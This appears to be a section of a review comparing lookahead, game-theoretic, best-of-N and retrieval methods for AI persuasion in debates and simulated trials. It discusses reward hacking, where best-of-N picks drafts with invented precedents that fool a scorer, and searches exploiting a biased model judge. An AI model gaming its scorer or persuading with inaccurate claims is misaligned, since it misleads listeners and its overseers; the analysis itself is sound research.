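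TreeDebater sets k to the number of rounds that remain, not counting the closing speeches, which only summarise. For the opening speech in favour of the motion, k is three, because the other side's opening and one rebuttal from each side are still to come. It is two for the other side's opening, one for the first rebuttal and zero for the second. B is therefore the better claim in every speech except the last rebuttal, where A's weakness no longer matters because nobody can answer.

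The strength scores come from two small Llama models that Wang and colleagues trained on arguments about 741 controversial motions. People had graded each argument as impactful, moderately impactful or not impactful, and the models predicted the grade correctly 67% of the time for support and 72% for attack. Because the models are wrong this often, a small difference between two scores means little, but the gap of 0.31 between A and B is large.

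During the debate, TreeDebater keeps notes in two "debate flow trees", one for each side's claims. After every speech, it adds new claims, attaches attacks to the claims they target, and marks those claims as attacked. It also counts how often the debaters have returned to each point. It uses these notes to list its possible next actions, which are to propose a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack one of the opponent's claims, or rebut an attack on its own. For each action, it searches the rehearsal trees for a similar claim and retrieves the prepared arguments with their strength scores.

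In TreeDebater, a language model rather than the calculation makes the final choice. The model reads the options, arguments and scores, decides which to use in the time available, and writes the speech. A simulated audience suggests revisions, and a text-to-speech model checks that the speech fits the time limit. TreeDebater therefore combines lookahead with something close to reranking. In human comparisons, it did better than an earlier debating system.

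With the notes, TreeDebater returned to its own main claims more often, as expert human debaters do, whereas the earlier system spent its rebuttals mostly on the opponent's latest speech. When Wang and colleagues removed the flow trees, TreeDebater's rebuttals became less varied. They also found that the rehearsal trees contained a similar claim for more than half of the actions TreeDebater considered. Containing a similar claim is easier than predicting what the opponent would say next.

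### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which Aryan recommends for verdict games too large to solve, explores promising moves more than others, whereas a rehearsal tree explores every branch equally. The program starts from the current conversation and follows the tree downwards, usually choosing moves that have done well but sometimes ones it has rarely tested. At the edge of the tree, it adds the possible next moves. It then simulates the rest of the conversation without storing it, scores the outcome, and uses that score to update the average for every move along the path. After many repetitions, the program uses the averages to choose which move to play. When the real reply arrives, it discards the branches that did not happen and searches again from the new position.

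Researchers used this method for persuasion before language models could argue both sides. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a chatbot that took the opposite side from British participants in arguments about the £9,000 annual university fee. The researchers wrote 146 arguments and recorded which ones attacked which. Participants chose their objections from a menu, so the chatbot never had to interpret free text.

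The simulated participant was built from survey data. For each argument, 80 people had rated how much they believed it. Another group had ranked concerns such as student finances, fairness and the quality of education, and decision trees used answers to personality and demographic questions to predict how a new participant would rank them. In each simulated turn, the program drew a belief for every available objection, kept the objections the participant believed, and ordered them by belief and concern. It then held back a random number of them, since people do not voice every objection they have.

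The score for a finished conversation was a measure of how well the chatbot's arguments addressed the participant's main concerns, multiplied by an estimate of the participant's belief in the chatbot's conclusion at the end. An argument that the participant believes but does not care about therefore scores poorly. Objections reduce belief. If a participant believes an argument at 0.8 and an objection to it at 0.6, belief in the argument falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. A successful answer to the objection restores part of the lost belief.

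Hadoux and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of the chatbot's moves, and participants waited between half a second and five seconds for a response. They compared 126 people who talked to this searching chatbot with 119 who talked to one that chose its counterarguments at random. On a scale from −3 to 3, opinions moved by an average of 0.162 towards the searching chatbot's side and 0.139 towards the random one's. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the averages are just 0.023 apart, and this result does not show a significant difference between the chatbots. The searching chatbot moved 52% of people in the intended direction, against 49% for the random one, but it also moved more people in the opposite direction, 41% against 37%.

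Even a larger effect would have been hard to attribute to lookahead, because the random chatbot lacked both the search and the information about participants. A chatbot that picked the argument closest to each participant's main concern, without any search, might have done equally well.

### A language model on both sides

GDP-Zero replaced the surveys and the menu with a language model. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) tested it on conversations in which a persuader asks someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. The April 2023 version of ChatGPT suggests the persuader's next type of move, writes both the persuader's words and the other person's reply, and estimates how well the conversation is going. The system needs no training. As in the study on university fees, the person who replies is also the person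 to be persuaded, so a single simulation stands in for both opponent and judge.

The program evaluates a position by adding a direct request for a donation and having the model write the other person's response ten times. A promise to donate counts as 1, a positive reaction as 0.5, a neutral one as 0, a negative one as −0.5 and a refusal as −1. For example, three promises, four positive reactions, two neutral ones and a refusal would average 0.4.

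At each step down the tree, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the move's average score so far, N(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that point, and c controls how much the program explores. With c = 1, suppose that one move has averaged 0.4 over six tries and another scored 0.2 on its only try. The first has a value of 0.4 + 2.65/7 = 0.78 and the second 0.2 + 2.65/2 = 1.52, so the program tries the second again. The bonus shrinks as the tries accumulate, and a move that keeps scoring badly drops out. In the end, the program picks the most-tried move and, from the versions it has already written, the wording with the highest estimated value.

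Yu and colleagues took 154 turns from recorded conversations and had ChatGPT compare the planned responses with its own unplanned ones. It preferred the planned response 50.7% of the time after five simulations, 53.2% after 20, and 59.3% after 50 simulations, which took more than twelve minutes per turn.

The difference was clearer in ratings from people who talked to the systems. On a five-point scale for how convincing the system was, 40 people gave GDP-Zero an average of 4.38, and 35 people gave plain ChatGPT 4.10. They also rated GDP-Zero less manipulative, at 2.29 against 2.96. This test used only ten simulations per turn, to keep the wait to about 35 seconds. At that setting, ChatGPT as judge had preferred the planned responses between 51% and 58% of the time, depending on the exploration setting. The groups were small, and each person rated only one system.

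The successor, NRPA-GD, does not use a search tree. In *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each type of move a weight. The program plays out whole conversations by drawing moves at random, and moves with higher weights are more likely to be drawn. A conversation that reaches its goal earns 1 point, minus 0.001 per turn. After each playout, the program updates the weights using the best conversation found so far. For each move in that conversation, it adds α(1 − P) to the move's weight, where P is the move's current probability and α is the step size. It also lowers the weight of each alternative by α times that alternative's probability. With three equally likely moves and α = 1, one update raises the chosen move's probability from 0.33 to 0.58.

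A level-1 search repeats this up to ten times. A level-2 search runs up to ten level-1 searches and learns from the best of them. Both stop early if they find no improvement. With GPT-4o mini writing the responses and an older ChatGPT model judging them, the judge chose level 1's responses over unplanned ones 68.6% of the time, level 2's 77.5% and GDP-Zero's 58.7%. Level 1 took about four minutes, compared with ten and a half for GDP-Zero and seventeen for level 2. Human raters compared the two levels only with each other, so the evidence that they beat GDP-Zero comes from one model's judgements.

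Keeping the best conversation suits a puzzle, where the same moves always lead to the same result, better than dialogue, where they can succeed or fail depending on the reply. If a sequence of moves works in 30% of simulated conversations, ten attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time, and the program will learn from that success. This prepares it for the most cooperative listener in the simulation, which is close to the opposite of minimax. An opposing lawyer won't be that cooperative, though a potential charity donor may well be.

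Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested one clearly competitive task, haggling over a price. With ChatGPT, going from level 1 to level 2 cut the average negotiation from 3.1 turns to 2.6, but the buyer's share of the gap between the two sides' target prices fell from 64% to 52%. The reward counts success and speed, so a search that optimises it is unlikely to favour holding out for a better price. With GPT-4o mini, the buyer's share rose slightly.

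### Solving a smaller game over styles

Searching over types of move simplifies the problem, and *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) simplifies it further by giving the agent a short list of instructions and solving the game over that list. In the paper's debates, the instructions are to argue by logic, by the speaker's credibility or by emotion. When two models trade fruit, the instructions are tones such as "assertive" and "submissive". A solver works out how often to use each instruction, and the language model writes a statement in the chosen style. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, also chooses a strategy before it writes.

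Gemp and colleagues build the game by having language models write statements under each instruction and score the finished conversations. Suppose this gives a debater the following chances of winning with each of two styles.

| | Opponent uses logic | Opponent uses emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Debater uses logic | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Debater uses emotion | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the debater always uses logic, the opponent will use emotion and limit the debater's win rate to 0.4. Always using emotion is worse, because the opponent will use logic and limit it to 0.3. A debater who picks between the two styles at random, with equal probability, wins half the debates whatever the opponent does. A debater who always picks the single best statement can't achieve this, because the opponent can predict the choice.

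The solver, counterfactual regret minimisation, finds such mixtures by repeated play. After each round, it calculates how much better a player would have done with each alternative at each point in the conversation, and shifts probability towards the alternatives that would have done better. Like piKL, it is a no-regret method, but it has no anchor to keep it near the model's usual behaviour. It doesn't need one here because every option on the list is an ordinary way of speaking.

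In debates scored 0 or 1 by a language model, a debater with no set style gained 0.106 on average by switching to the solver's advice. When both debaters followed the advice, either could gain only 0.024 by abandoning it. The gains in fruit trading and in scheduling meetings were just under 0.04. Gemp and colleagues checked the scoring model on trades and meetings, where they could calculate the correct payoff, but a debate has no correct payoff to check against.

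The solver also has no control over the words. Another model could recognise the intended debating style in 75 of 100 statements, so in the other 25 the writer had either ignored the instruction or followed it too weakly. A style is a coarse choice, too, since an instruction to use logic doesn't help the defence lawyer decide whether to contest the receipts. A second solver partly addresses this by adding options. It finds an equilibrium for the current list, samples new instructions at random, adds the one that does best against that equilibrium, and repeats.

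### When the simulated reply is wrong

All these methods depend on simulated replies, and the errors in them build up. If each simulated turn has an 80% chance of resembling what the opponent would do, the chance that every turn does is 51% over three turns and 33% over five. Yu and colleagues point out that storing a slightly unlikely reply in a search tree can distort everything the program simulates below it. The program may then spend most of its time planning for exchanges that won't happen.

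GDP-Zero's remedy is open-loop search. Each point in the tree stands for a sequence of move types, such as a greeting followed by a request, rather than particular words. Each time the search returns to that point, the model writes a new version of the exchange, until there are three to draw from, so one strange reply affects only some of the simulations. According to Yu and colleagues, this contributed more to GDP-Zero's persuasiveness than any other component they tested. But it needs enough simulations to revisit the same points. With only ten simulations, using three versions instead of one increased planning time from 16 to 36 seconds, while ChatGPT's preference for the planned responses rose only from 49.6% to 50.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

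Shallow trees limit the damage more directly. Aryan's prosecutor searches one exchange ahead, and TreeDebater searches at most three levels ahead. But a shallow search will miss any plan whose benefit comes later. In cross-examination, for example, a lawyer may get a witness to commit to a story before producing the document that contradicts it. A program that searches only as far as the first answer would rate the early questions as pointless. Searching again after every real reply also limits the damage, because errors in the old simulation do not carry over into the new one.

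TreeDebater's γ reduces the influence of errors in the scores of later replies, although its designers introduced it for a different reason. At γ = 0.8, an error in a counterargument's score counts for 80% of its size, and an error in the score of the answer to it counts for 64%. If all the scores have independent errors of the same typical size, the depth-2 strength still has a typical error about 1.4 times as large as that of the depth-0 score, compared with 1.7 times without γ. A depth-2 score is noisier than a simple rating of the claim, so it is better only if the replies add more information than noise. Taking the maximum also adds a bias, because the model has often overrated the counterargument with the highest score.

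These remedies work best against random errors. If the model playing the plaintiff's lawyer has no information about the payment records, it will leave them out of all three versions of its reply, at any depth and any value of γ. The search can make such a gap more harmful because it favours the draft that the simulated opponent answers worst. That answer may be weak because the draft is strong or because the simulation has missed the best reply.

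## Choosing without lookahead: style prompts, several drafts and a judge model

In most lookahead systems, the same model writes both the drafts and the simulated replies. If it can bring up the payment records when it plays the plaintiff's lawyer, it may well account for them when it writes the objection. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people argue and answer one another, so a capable model's first statement often already addresses the obvious reply. In that case, lookahead repeats a prediction the model has already made and adds the simulation's errors.

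Lookahead also takes more model calls than reranking, nine instead of two for three drafts. A developer could use the other seven for more drafts or a better scorer. A model that scores a draft directly only has to predict the judge's reaction, whereas lookahead must also predict the opponent's reply, and that prediction may be wrong.

The weak point in this argument is that a model can be able to predict a reply without considering it when choosing what to say. A model that accuses somebody of theft half the time could probably write the plaintiff's answer to that accusation if a developer asked for it. Only experiments can show how much a better prompt or a judge model improves the choice without asking the model to write the reply first.

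### Telling the model how to argue

The easiest change is to the prompt. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 language models try to change their opinions on political issues. A basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt that stressed facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Two prompts from the psychology of persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic one.

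The information prompt seems to work by getting the model to make more claims. With it, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. Nobody in these conversations was arguing the other side, whereas in court an opposing lawyer could attack each doubtful claim.

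*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also suggests that the amount of text matters. AI systems persuaded people more than world championship debaters did, but after coaching, expert humans could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

A prompt that helps one model can fail with another. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model was the most persuasive model tested when given a plain prompt but the least persuasive when given an information prompt. A Claude model was the most persuasive with the information prompt.

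### Nine characters in a simulated courtroom

*Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation* (Siedler, 2026) applies style prompts to trials. Its Strategic Courtroom Framework gives each lawyer one or more of nine traits: charismatic, folksy, moralistic, pedantic, quantitative, tenacious, provocative, transparent and methodical. A short prompt gives the agent's role and traits, with instructions to match its tone to them and be very concise. In a sample trial, the folksy defence calls its client "a hard-working fella" and addresses a jury, although there is no jury, only a judge model.

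One agent, or a team of usually three, represents each side. After the opening statements, the prosecution argues each legal issue and the defence answers, for one or more rounds. Each side then summarises its case. The judge reads only the summaries and returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty, with a confidence between 0 and 1. A language model wrote the ten cases and Siedler checked them by hand. Six are civil disputes, such as a contested eviction, but the judge still has to choose between guilty and not guilty.

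Siedler ran more than 7,000 trials, some with DeepSeek-R1 and some with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rated the traits on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time. Quantitative was the best defence trait in six of the seven setups, and charismatic was the best prosecution trait. In their best setups, charismatic won 63.8% of its trials for the prosecution and quantitative won 37.5% for the defence. When Siedler reran identical cases, the verdict changed 23% of the time with one round of argument and 8% with three.

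Siedler concludes that combining traits makes a side more persuasive and that about three rounds work best. The ratings don't establish either claim. These are the averages behind the first:

| Setups | Average prosecution rating | Average defence rating |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 1693.3 | 1558.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1693.3 | 1558.0 |
| Two traits | 1786.1 | 1885.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1786.1 | 1885.3 |

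The rows match because every one-trait setup ran on DeepSeek-R1 and every two-trait setup ran on Gemini. The higher ratings could come from the second trait, the change of model, or both. Siedler also states that ratings from different models are not comparable, which would rule out this comparison.

Comparing one round with three has the same problem, because both Gemini setups had three rounds. The average defence rating rises from 1547.3 with one round to 1725.3 with three. If we count only the DeepSeek setups, it rises to about 1565, and the prosecution's rating falls slightly, from 1706 to about 1692. The drop in reversals may be real, but it shows that verdicts became more repeatable, not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that always convicted would never reverse itself.

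The comparison between teams and single agents is fairer, since three pairs of setups differ in nothing else. In all three, the team's best defence trait was rated higher than the single agent's, by 22, 69 and 76 points. The team's best prosecution trait was rated 45 points higher in one pair and a few points lower in the other two. Each rating compared here is the highest of nine, and the highest tends to owe something to luck, so this is modest evidence that teams help the defence.

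Siedler also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose the defence's traits. It read the case and the prosecution's traits, then named three traits for the defence and could invent new ones. Its reward was the judge's confidence in the verdict, counted as positive for an acquittal and negative for a conviction. Over 500 training trials it produced traits such as "evidence-weaver" and "measured-skeptic", along with vague ones such as "smart". The defence won 41.1% of trials with the model's traits, compared with 37.5% for the best fixed pair and 36.2% for the best fixed trio.

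The 37.5% win rate is for the Gemini defence, but the selector was trained with DeepSeek-R1 agents, so this comparison probably mixes models too. Even with a single model, a 3.6-point lead could easily be chance unless each side played about 1,400 trials, and Siedler doesn't report the number of trials for this comparison.

The judge in each trial is the same model as the lawyers, with instructions to be fair and ethical, and no person judged any of the trials. Siedler acknowledges that such a judge may favour language like its own. Fresh copies of the judge agreed on more than 85% of the verdicts they rechecked, but copies of one model would share its biases. Every lawyer in the experiment has a trait, so the results can rank styles against one another but can't show that any style beats plain prompting.

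### Drafting many statements and keeping one

A model that writes several drafts doesn't need to predict which style will work. In Khan and colleagues' version of best-of-N, the debater writes at a fairly high temperature, which makes the wording more random, so the drafts differ. The program discards drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. To have enough left, it generates three times as many as it needs, or 48 for N = 16. It also checks each quotation against the story and marks whether it is accurate.

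The program then adds each draft to the transcript and prompts the preference model to choose which debater is right, A or B. A draft's score is the log-probability the model assigns to the letter for the draft's side. Both debaters speak at the same time, so the program uses a placeholder for the opponent's statement, in which the opponent only claims to have the better answer. In one example, two drafts scored −0.00015 and −0.048, which are probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Such high probabilities are unsurprising because the placeholder contains no argument.

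To see how the number of drafts matters, suppose the judge's ratings of a model's drafts would follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 50 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that the scorer gives each draft exactly the rating the judge would.

| Drafts | Expected rating of the best draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 60.3 |
| 8 | 64.2 |
| 16 | 67.7 |
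| 32 | 70.7 |
| 64 | 73.4 |

The second draft adds 5.6 points, while going from 32 drafts to 64 adds only 2.7. A new draft helps only if it scores higher than the best so far, which becomes less likely as the best improves. For normally distributed scores, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 log N) standard deviations on the expected lead of the best of N drafts over the average. The expected lead approaches this limit as N grows.

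The gain is also proportional to how much the drafts' ratings vary. With a standard deviation of 3, sixteen drafts would raise the rating by 5.3 points instead of 17.7. Choosing among drafts therefore helps little if the model writes nearly the same objection each time.

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, debaters became more persuasive as the number of drafts increased, up to 16. GPT-4-Turbo did not improve further with 32, but the researchers also raised the temperature when they tested that number, which may have made the drafts worse. The choice of model mattered more than the number of drafts. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts rated 141 Elo points above Claude 2.1 with one draft, which corresponds to winning 69% of their debates. GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts rated 60 points below the same Claude debater, which corresponds to winning 41%.

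In critique-and-refine, a critic model that has read the story writes several critiques of a draft, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument in response. This could add a point that every original draft missed, such as the dispute over causation missing from all three drafts about the receipts. Critique-and-refine made debaters more persuasive than a single draft did, but less persuasive than best-of-N did. Combining the two methods also did worse than best-of-N alone for the same number of calls to the debater. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. The critic sometimes asked for evidence that the debater's side didn't have, and debaters defending the wrong answer then conceded more often.

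### When the scorer and the judge disagree

A scorer helps only if it gives higher ratings to the drafts that the judge would rate higher. If its errors are random and its ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's, using it to pick the best of sixteen drafts in the example above raises the judge's expected rating to 58.8. A perfect scorer would achieve almost the same rating with three drafts.

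Khan and colleagues tested using one model to score drafts and another to judge the debates. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, scored the drafts, while GPT-4-Turbo still judged. The judge picked the correct answer less often than when GPT-4-Turbo did both jobs. The researchers attribute this to the two models' different preferences and recommend using the same model for both. The evidence about persuasion is indirect, because they did not measure the debaters' win rates again with the new scorer. GPT-4-Base also had a strong bias towards whichever answer came first, so it may have been a worse scorer.

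Matching the scorer to a model judge may not help with people. Khan and colleagues had human judges read debates by Claude 2.1, with each argument chosen from four drafts, and by GPT-3.5, with each chosen from sixteen. Model judges had put these debaters 139 Elo points apart, but the human judges' results were very similar for both. If people and models find different arguments persuasive, a scorer that predicts a model's verdict will pick some drafts that don't persuade people.

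Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scorer on 56,283 conversations with people to predict how much each response would change the listener's belief. The persuading model then used the highest-scoring of at least 12 responses at every turn. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open Llama models. For models that their developers had trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, it added only 0.63 points, little more than a quarter of the average gain from the information prompt. The researchers suggest that these models' responses may vary less, which would give the scorer less to choose from.

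Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates among 13 students and nine versions of three language models. Three versions used a basic prompt. In another three, a group of agents proposed sentences and a "most persuasive choice" agent selected among them. The last three added retrieved material to this setup. Crowd workers compared excerpts and ranked all nine versions above every student.

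The same debates also had a formal winner. A side lost if it conceded the opponent's original claim or withdrew its own, and the models did much worse by this measure. The gap between the two rankings was even larger for the versions with selection or retrieval. A side may lose because it concedes readily or because its argument is weak. Still, the selecting agent was looking for persuasive sentences, and it would need a different scorer to win under a judge who counts concessions.

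### How more drafts can make the choice worse

Random errors make a scorer less useful, but they don't make choosing from sixteen drafts worse than writing just one. Errors that favour a particular kind of bad draft can make it worse. Suppose one draft in a hundred has a flaw, such as an invented precedent, that makes the scorer always rank it first, although the judge would rate it at only 20. The scorer is otherwise perfect, and the other drafts are as before.

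| Drafts | Chance of at least one such draft | Expected rating of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.7 |
| 4 | 4% | 58.7 |
| 8 | 8% | 60.8 |
| 16 | 15% | 60.6 |
| 32 | 28% | 56.8 |
| 64 | 47% | 48.1 |

Quality peaks at around eight to sixteen drafts, and choosing from 64 gives a worse result than writing only one. The scorer's ratings keep rising even as quality falls, which machine learning researchers call reward hacking. A developer who looked only at the ratings would see steady improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, so the harm comes from the scorer's errors and not from choosing among drafts.

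Testing the scorer on ordinary drafts may not reveal the problem, since in the example it is right about 99 drafts in 100. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a scorer can be accurate on the drafting model's typical outputs and still be wrong about the ones that get selected.

Khan and colleagues found an error of this kind in their model judge, which favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. Debaters using critique-and-refine wrote longer arguments, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these debaters were winning on merit, so they imposed the word limit. The limit addressed only this error. Model judges also sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them.

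Best-of-N has one built-in protection because it can only choose something the model has written. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a limit on how far it can move from the model's normal behaviour. The KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 nats for sixteen drafts. This limit keeps the speech natural without the explicit penalty that LinguaGame needs. But the limit rises with N, and with more drafts, best-of-N can more easily find a rare bad one.

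A developer can also stop drafting earlier. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If the scores of incorrect answers vary widely enough, an incorrect answer will eventually get the top score as more drafts are added. The researchers derive a warning signal that needs only the scores, but it suits problems where correct and incorrect answers form two separate groups of scores, which drafts of a legal objection seldom do.

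### Borrowing from earlier debates

With retrieval, the model can read records of past debates before it writes. These contain real arguments and the replies they drew, so they can replace some of the exchanges the model would have to invent when using lookahead. A model playing a defence lawyer, for example, might learn from earlier disputes over unstamped receipts that plaintiffs tend to answer with payment records.

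*R-Debater* builds its database from 1,000 formal debates in Chinese. A language model labels every speech with the types of argument it uses, such as analogy or expert opinion, and grades how well it uses each. During a new debate, the system extracts keywords from the transcript, finds matching speeches and keeps those closest in meaning to the current debate. It then selects examples of the argument types that score well. Another agent restates the opponent's case as a chain of simple logical claims and looks for contradictions and unsupported assumptions. The drafting model receives the examples and this analysis before it writes, and its draft then goes through the cycle of checking and rewriting.

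The researchers tested the system on 32 other debates, using an automatic measure that combines persuasiveness, logic and factual support.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.641 | 0.591 | 0.647 |
| Simple retrieval | 0.770 | 0.747 | 0.766 |
| Agent4Debate, an earlier multi-agent system | 0.783 | 0.773 | 0.767 |
| *R-Debater* | 0.822 | 0.819 | 0.830 |

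Simple retrieval, which pastes the material it finds into the prompt, accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over plain prompting. Most of that gain comes from factual support, where GPT-4o's score rose from 0.226 to 0.609. This is some of the best evidence for putting effort into finding material instead of simulating replies, although none of the four systems used lookahead.

Human readers' choices did not match the measure's result for simple retrieval. Twenty members of a university debating association compared speeches from the four systems. They chose the full system's speeches 76.32% of the time, Agent4Debate's 15.79%, plain prompting's 7.89% and simple retrieval's never. Those percentages fit 29, 6, 3 and 0 out of 38 choices. The preference for the full system is clear even in so small a sample, but the choices provide no evidence that simply adding retrieved material to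 the prompt helps.

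## Does anticipating responses beat prompting and reranking?

Three studies compare an agent that anticipates responses in a debate or trial with one that does not. Ye and colleagues tested LinguaGame, which predicts what a listener will understand. Aryan tested a prosecutor agent that simulates one exchange ahead, and Wang and colleagues tested TreeDebater, which rehearses attacks and answers before the debate. The anticipating agent did better in all three studies, but it also had other advantages, such as more drafts, more model calls or better control of a speech's length.

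### Ratings of whole dialogues

Ye and colleagues built three versions of one system, all on Qwen2.5-32B. In the plain version, agents receive only their roles and the procedure. In the second, an agent also chooses an intent and a strategy before it speaks. The full version adds the three drafts and the signalling game. Each version produced 50 trials based on Chinese civil judgments covering 50 causes of action, and 50 debates on controversial propositions from Quora.

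Eight graduate students rated the dialogues out of 5 without knowing which version had produced them. Four linguistics students rated clarity and conciseness, and four law students rated argument and tactic. Tactic covers how well speakers adapt to what the other side has said.

| | Plain | With intents | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Conciseness | 3.59 | 3.71 | 4.16 |
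| Argument | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Tactic | 3.34 | 3.39 | 4.01 |

Choosing an intent first made little difference, apart from slightly more concise speech. Nearly all the improvement in argument and tactic came with the full version, which added about 0.6 to each rating. The students agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.62 for the law students and 0.79 for the linguists (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Shorter dialogues don't explain the improvement, because the average dialogue fell from 114 utterances in the plain version to 79 with intents, then stayed about the same length, at 81, in the full version, when the ratings rose.

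The full version differs from the second in two ways, though. It asks the model for three drafts, and it uses the game to choose among them. No version writes three drafts and picks one without the game. Ye and colleagues credit the game because both versions choose intents and strategies in the same way. That makes better intents an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out the drafting, since a model may write better drafts when it has to write three side by side.

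The game also changed only 1,366 of 8,139 utterances, or about 14 per dialogue. In the other 83%, the model's initial favourite won anyway.

The sample sizes in the human check give another reason to suspect the drafting. Ye and colleagues sampled 500 changed utterances from the trials and 500 from the debates. The 50 debates averaged 36 utterances each, or about 1,800 in total, so the game must have changed more than a quarter of the debate utterances. That leaves at most 866 changes among roughly 6,300 trial utterances, or 14%. The game therefore changed utterances at least about twice as often in debates as in trials, yet ratings rose by almost the same amount over the version with intents. The argument rating rose by 0.60 in trials and 0.58 in debates, and the tactic rating rose by 0.61 in trials and 0.63 in debates.

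If the game's choices had produced the improvement, the debates should probably have gained more than the trials. This is only indirect evidence, because one good change early in a trial can improve everything after it. But we would expect equal gains if much of the improvement came from the drafting prompt, which applied to every turn in both settings.

### The game against three rerankers

Ye and colleagues also had three language models rerank the same drafts. When a method picked a different draft from the one the model initially preferred, annotators read the preceding utterance and all three drafts, then chose the draft that followed best. They judged a sample of 1,000 changes for the game and for Llama-3.1, and every change for the other two models.

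| Method | Turns changed | Annotators preferred the new choice | The remaining draft | The initial choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1,366 | 78.1% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 972 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 318 | 44.0% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 1,503 | 36.7% | 40.8% | 22.5% |

A random choice among the three drafts would match the annotators' favourite a third of the time, and Llama-3.1 did little better. When it replaced the initial choice with another draft, annotators liked that draft less than the remaining one.

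Each method changed a different set of turns, so the percentages are not directly comparable. A method that stepped in only when one draft was obviously bad would score very well. A fairer measure covers all 8,139 turns and counts how many more times a method matched the annotators than the initial choice did. Turns that a method left alone add nothing to this count. For the game, the net gain is

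1,366 × (0.781 − 0.095) ≈ 937 turns,

or 11.5% of the total. It is about 213 turns for Llama-3.1, 165 for DeepSeek-V3 and 84 for Qwen2.5. These estimates assume that the sampled changes are typical of the rest. Measured this way, the game's lead is larger than the percentages suggest, and Llama-3.1 overtakes DeepSeek-V3 because it changed more turns.

This comparison is the best evidence in the three studies for choosing what to say by predicting the response. Every method chose from the same drafts, and the game-based method picked the annotators' favourite clearly more often, even compared with a reranker using the same Qwen model.

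The test suits the game, however, because annotators judged how well a draft followed the preceding utterance, and a draft with an obvious purpose will usually do well both on that and on the game's own score. The rerankers read the whole dialogue but the annotators did not, so a reranker that avoided an objection because the judge had already rejected it twice would get no credit for that. The annotators also did not judge which draft was more persuasive or more likely to win.

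The rerankers also made only one judgment per turn, while the game used six calls to infer an intent and a strategy from each of three drafts. Ye and colleagues tuned the relative weight of intent and strategy in pilot experiments, but report no similar tuning of the reranking prompt. All three reranking models date from 2024 or early 2025, and a current reasoning model might choose much better.

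No one rated whole dialogues produced with a reranker either. The 0.6 improvement in argument and tactic was measured against a system that wrote one statement per turn, and a reranker with three drafts might have achieved much of it.

### One case and one judge

Aryan measured how often each side won, which Ye and colleagues did not. GPT-4o played the roles in 200 simulated trials. The strategic prosecutor won 64% of its 100 trials, and a naive prosecutor won 27% of its 100. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 24 to 50 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But all 200 trials used the same invented case, and more runs of it would not show whether the result holds for other cases.

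A search can find a weak point in this case. Aryan had the judge lean towards guilt if the suspect gave vague answers about being seen by witnesses, and had the defence use denials, evasions and misleading statements. A prosecutor who asks about the witnesses will therefore often win.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. The evidence has five parts: fingerprints, a torn jacket, text messages, witnesses and signs of a struggle. Suppose the trial consists of one question, the prosecutor picks its subject at random, and only a question about the witnesses leads to a conviction. A prosecutor who asks the first question picked will win 20% of the time. One who tries ten questions in simulation will ask about the witnesses at least once 89% of the time, and will see the conviction if the simulated judge also convicts only on that question.

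The judge's bias alone could thus produce a gap bigger than the real one. A prosecutor might not need to simulate the defence's answer to exploit that bias. If their prompts described the bias, a reranker choosing from ten questions could find the same question, and so could a plain prosecutor.

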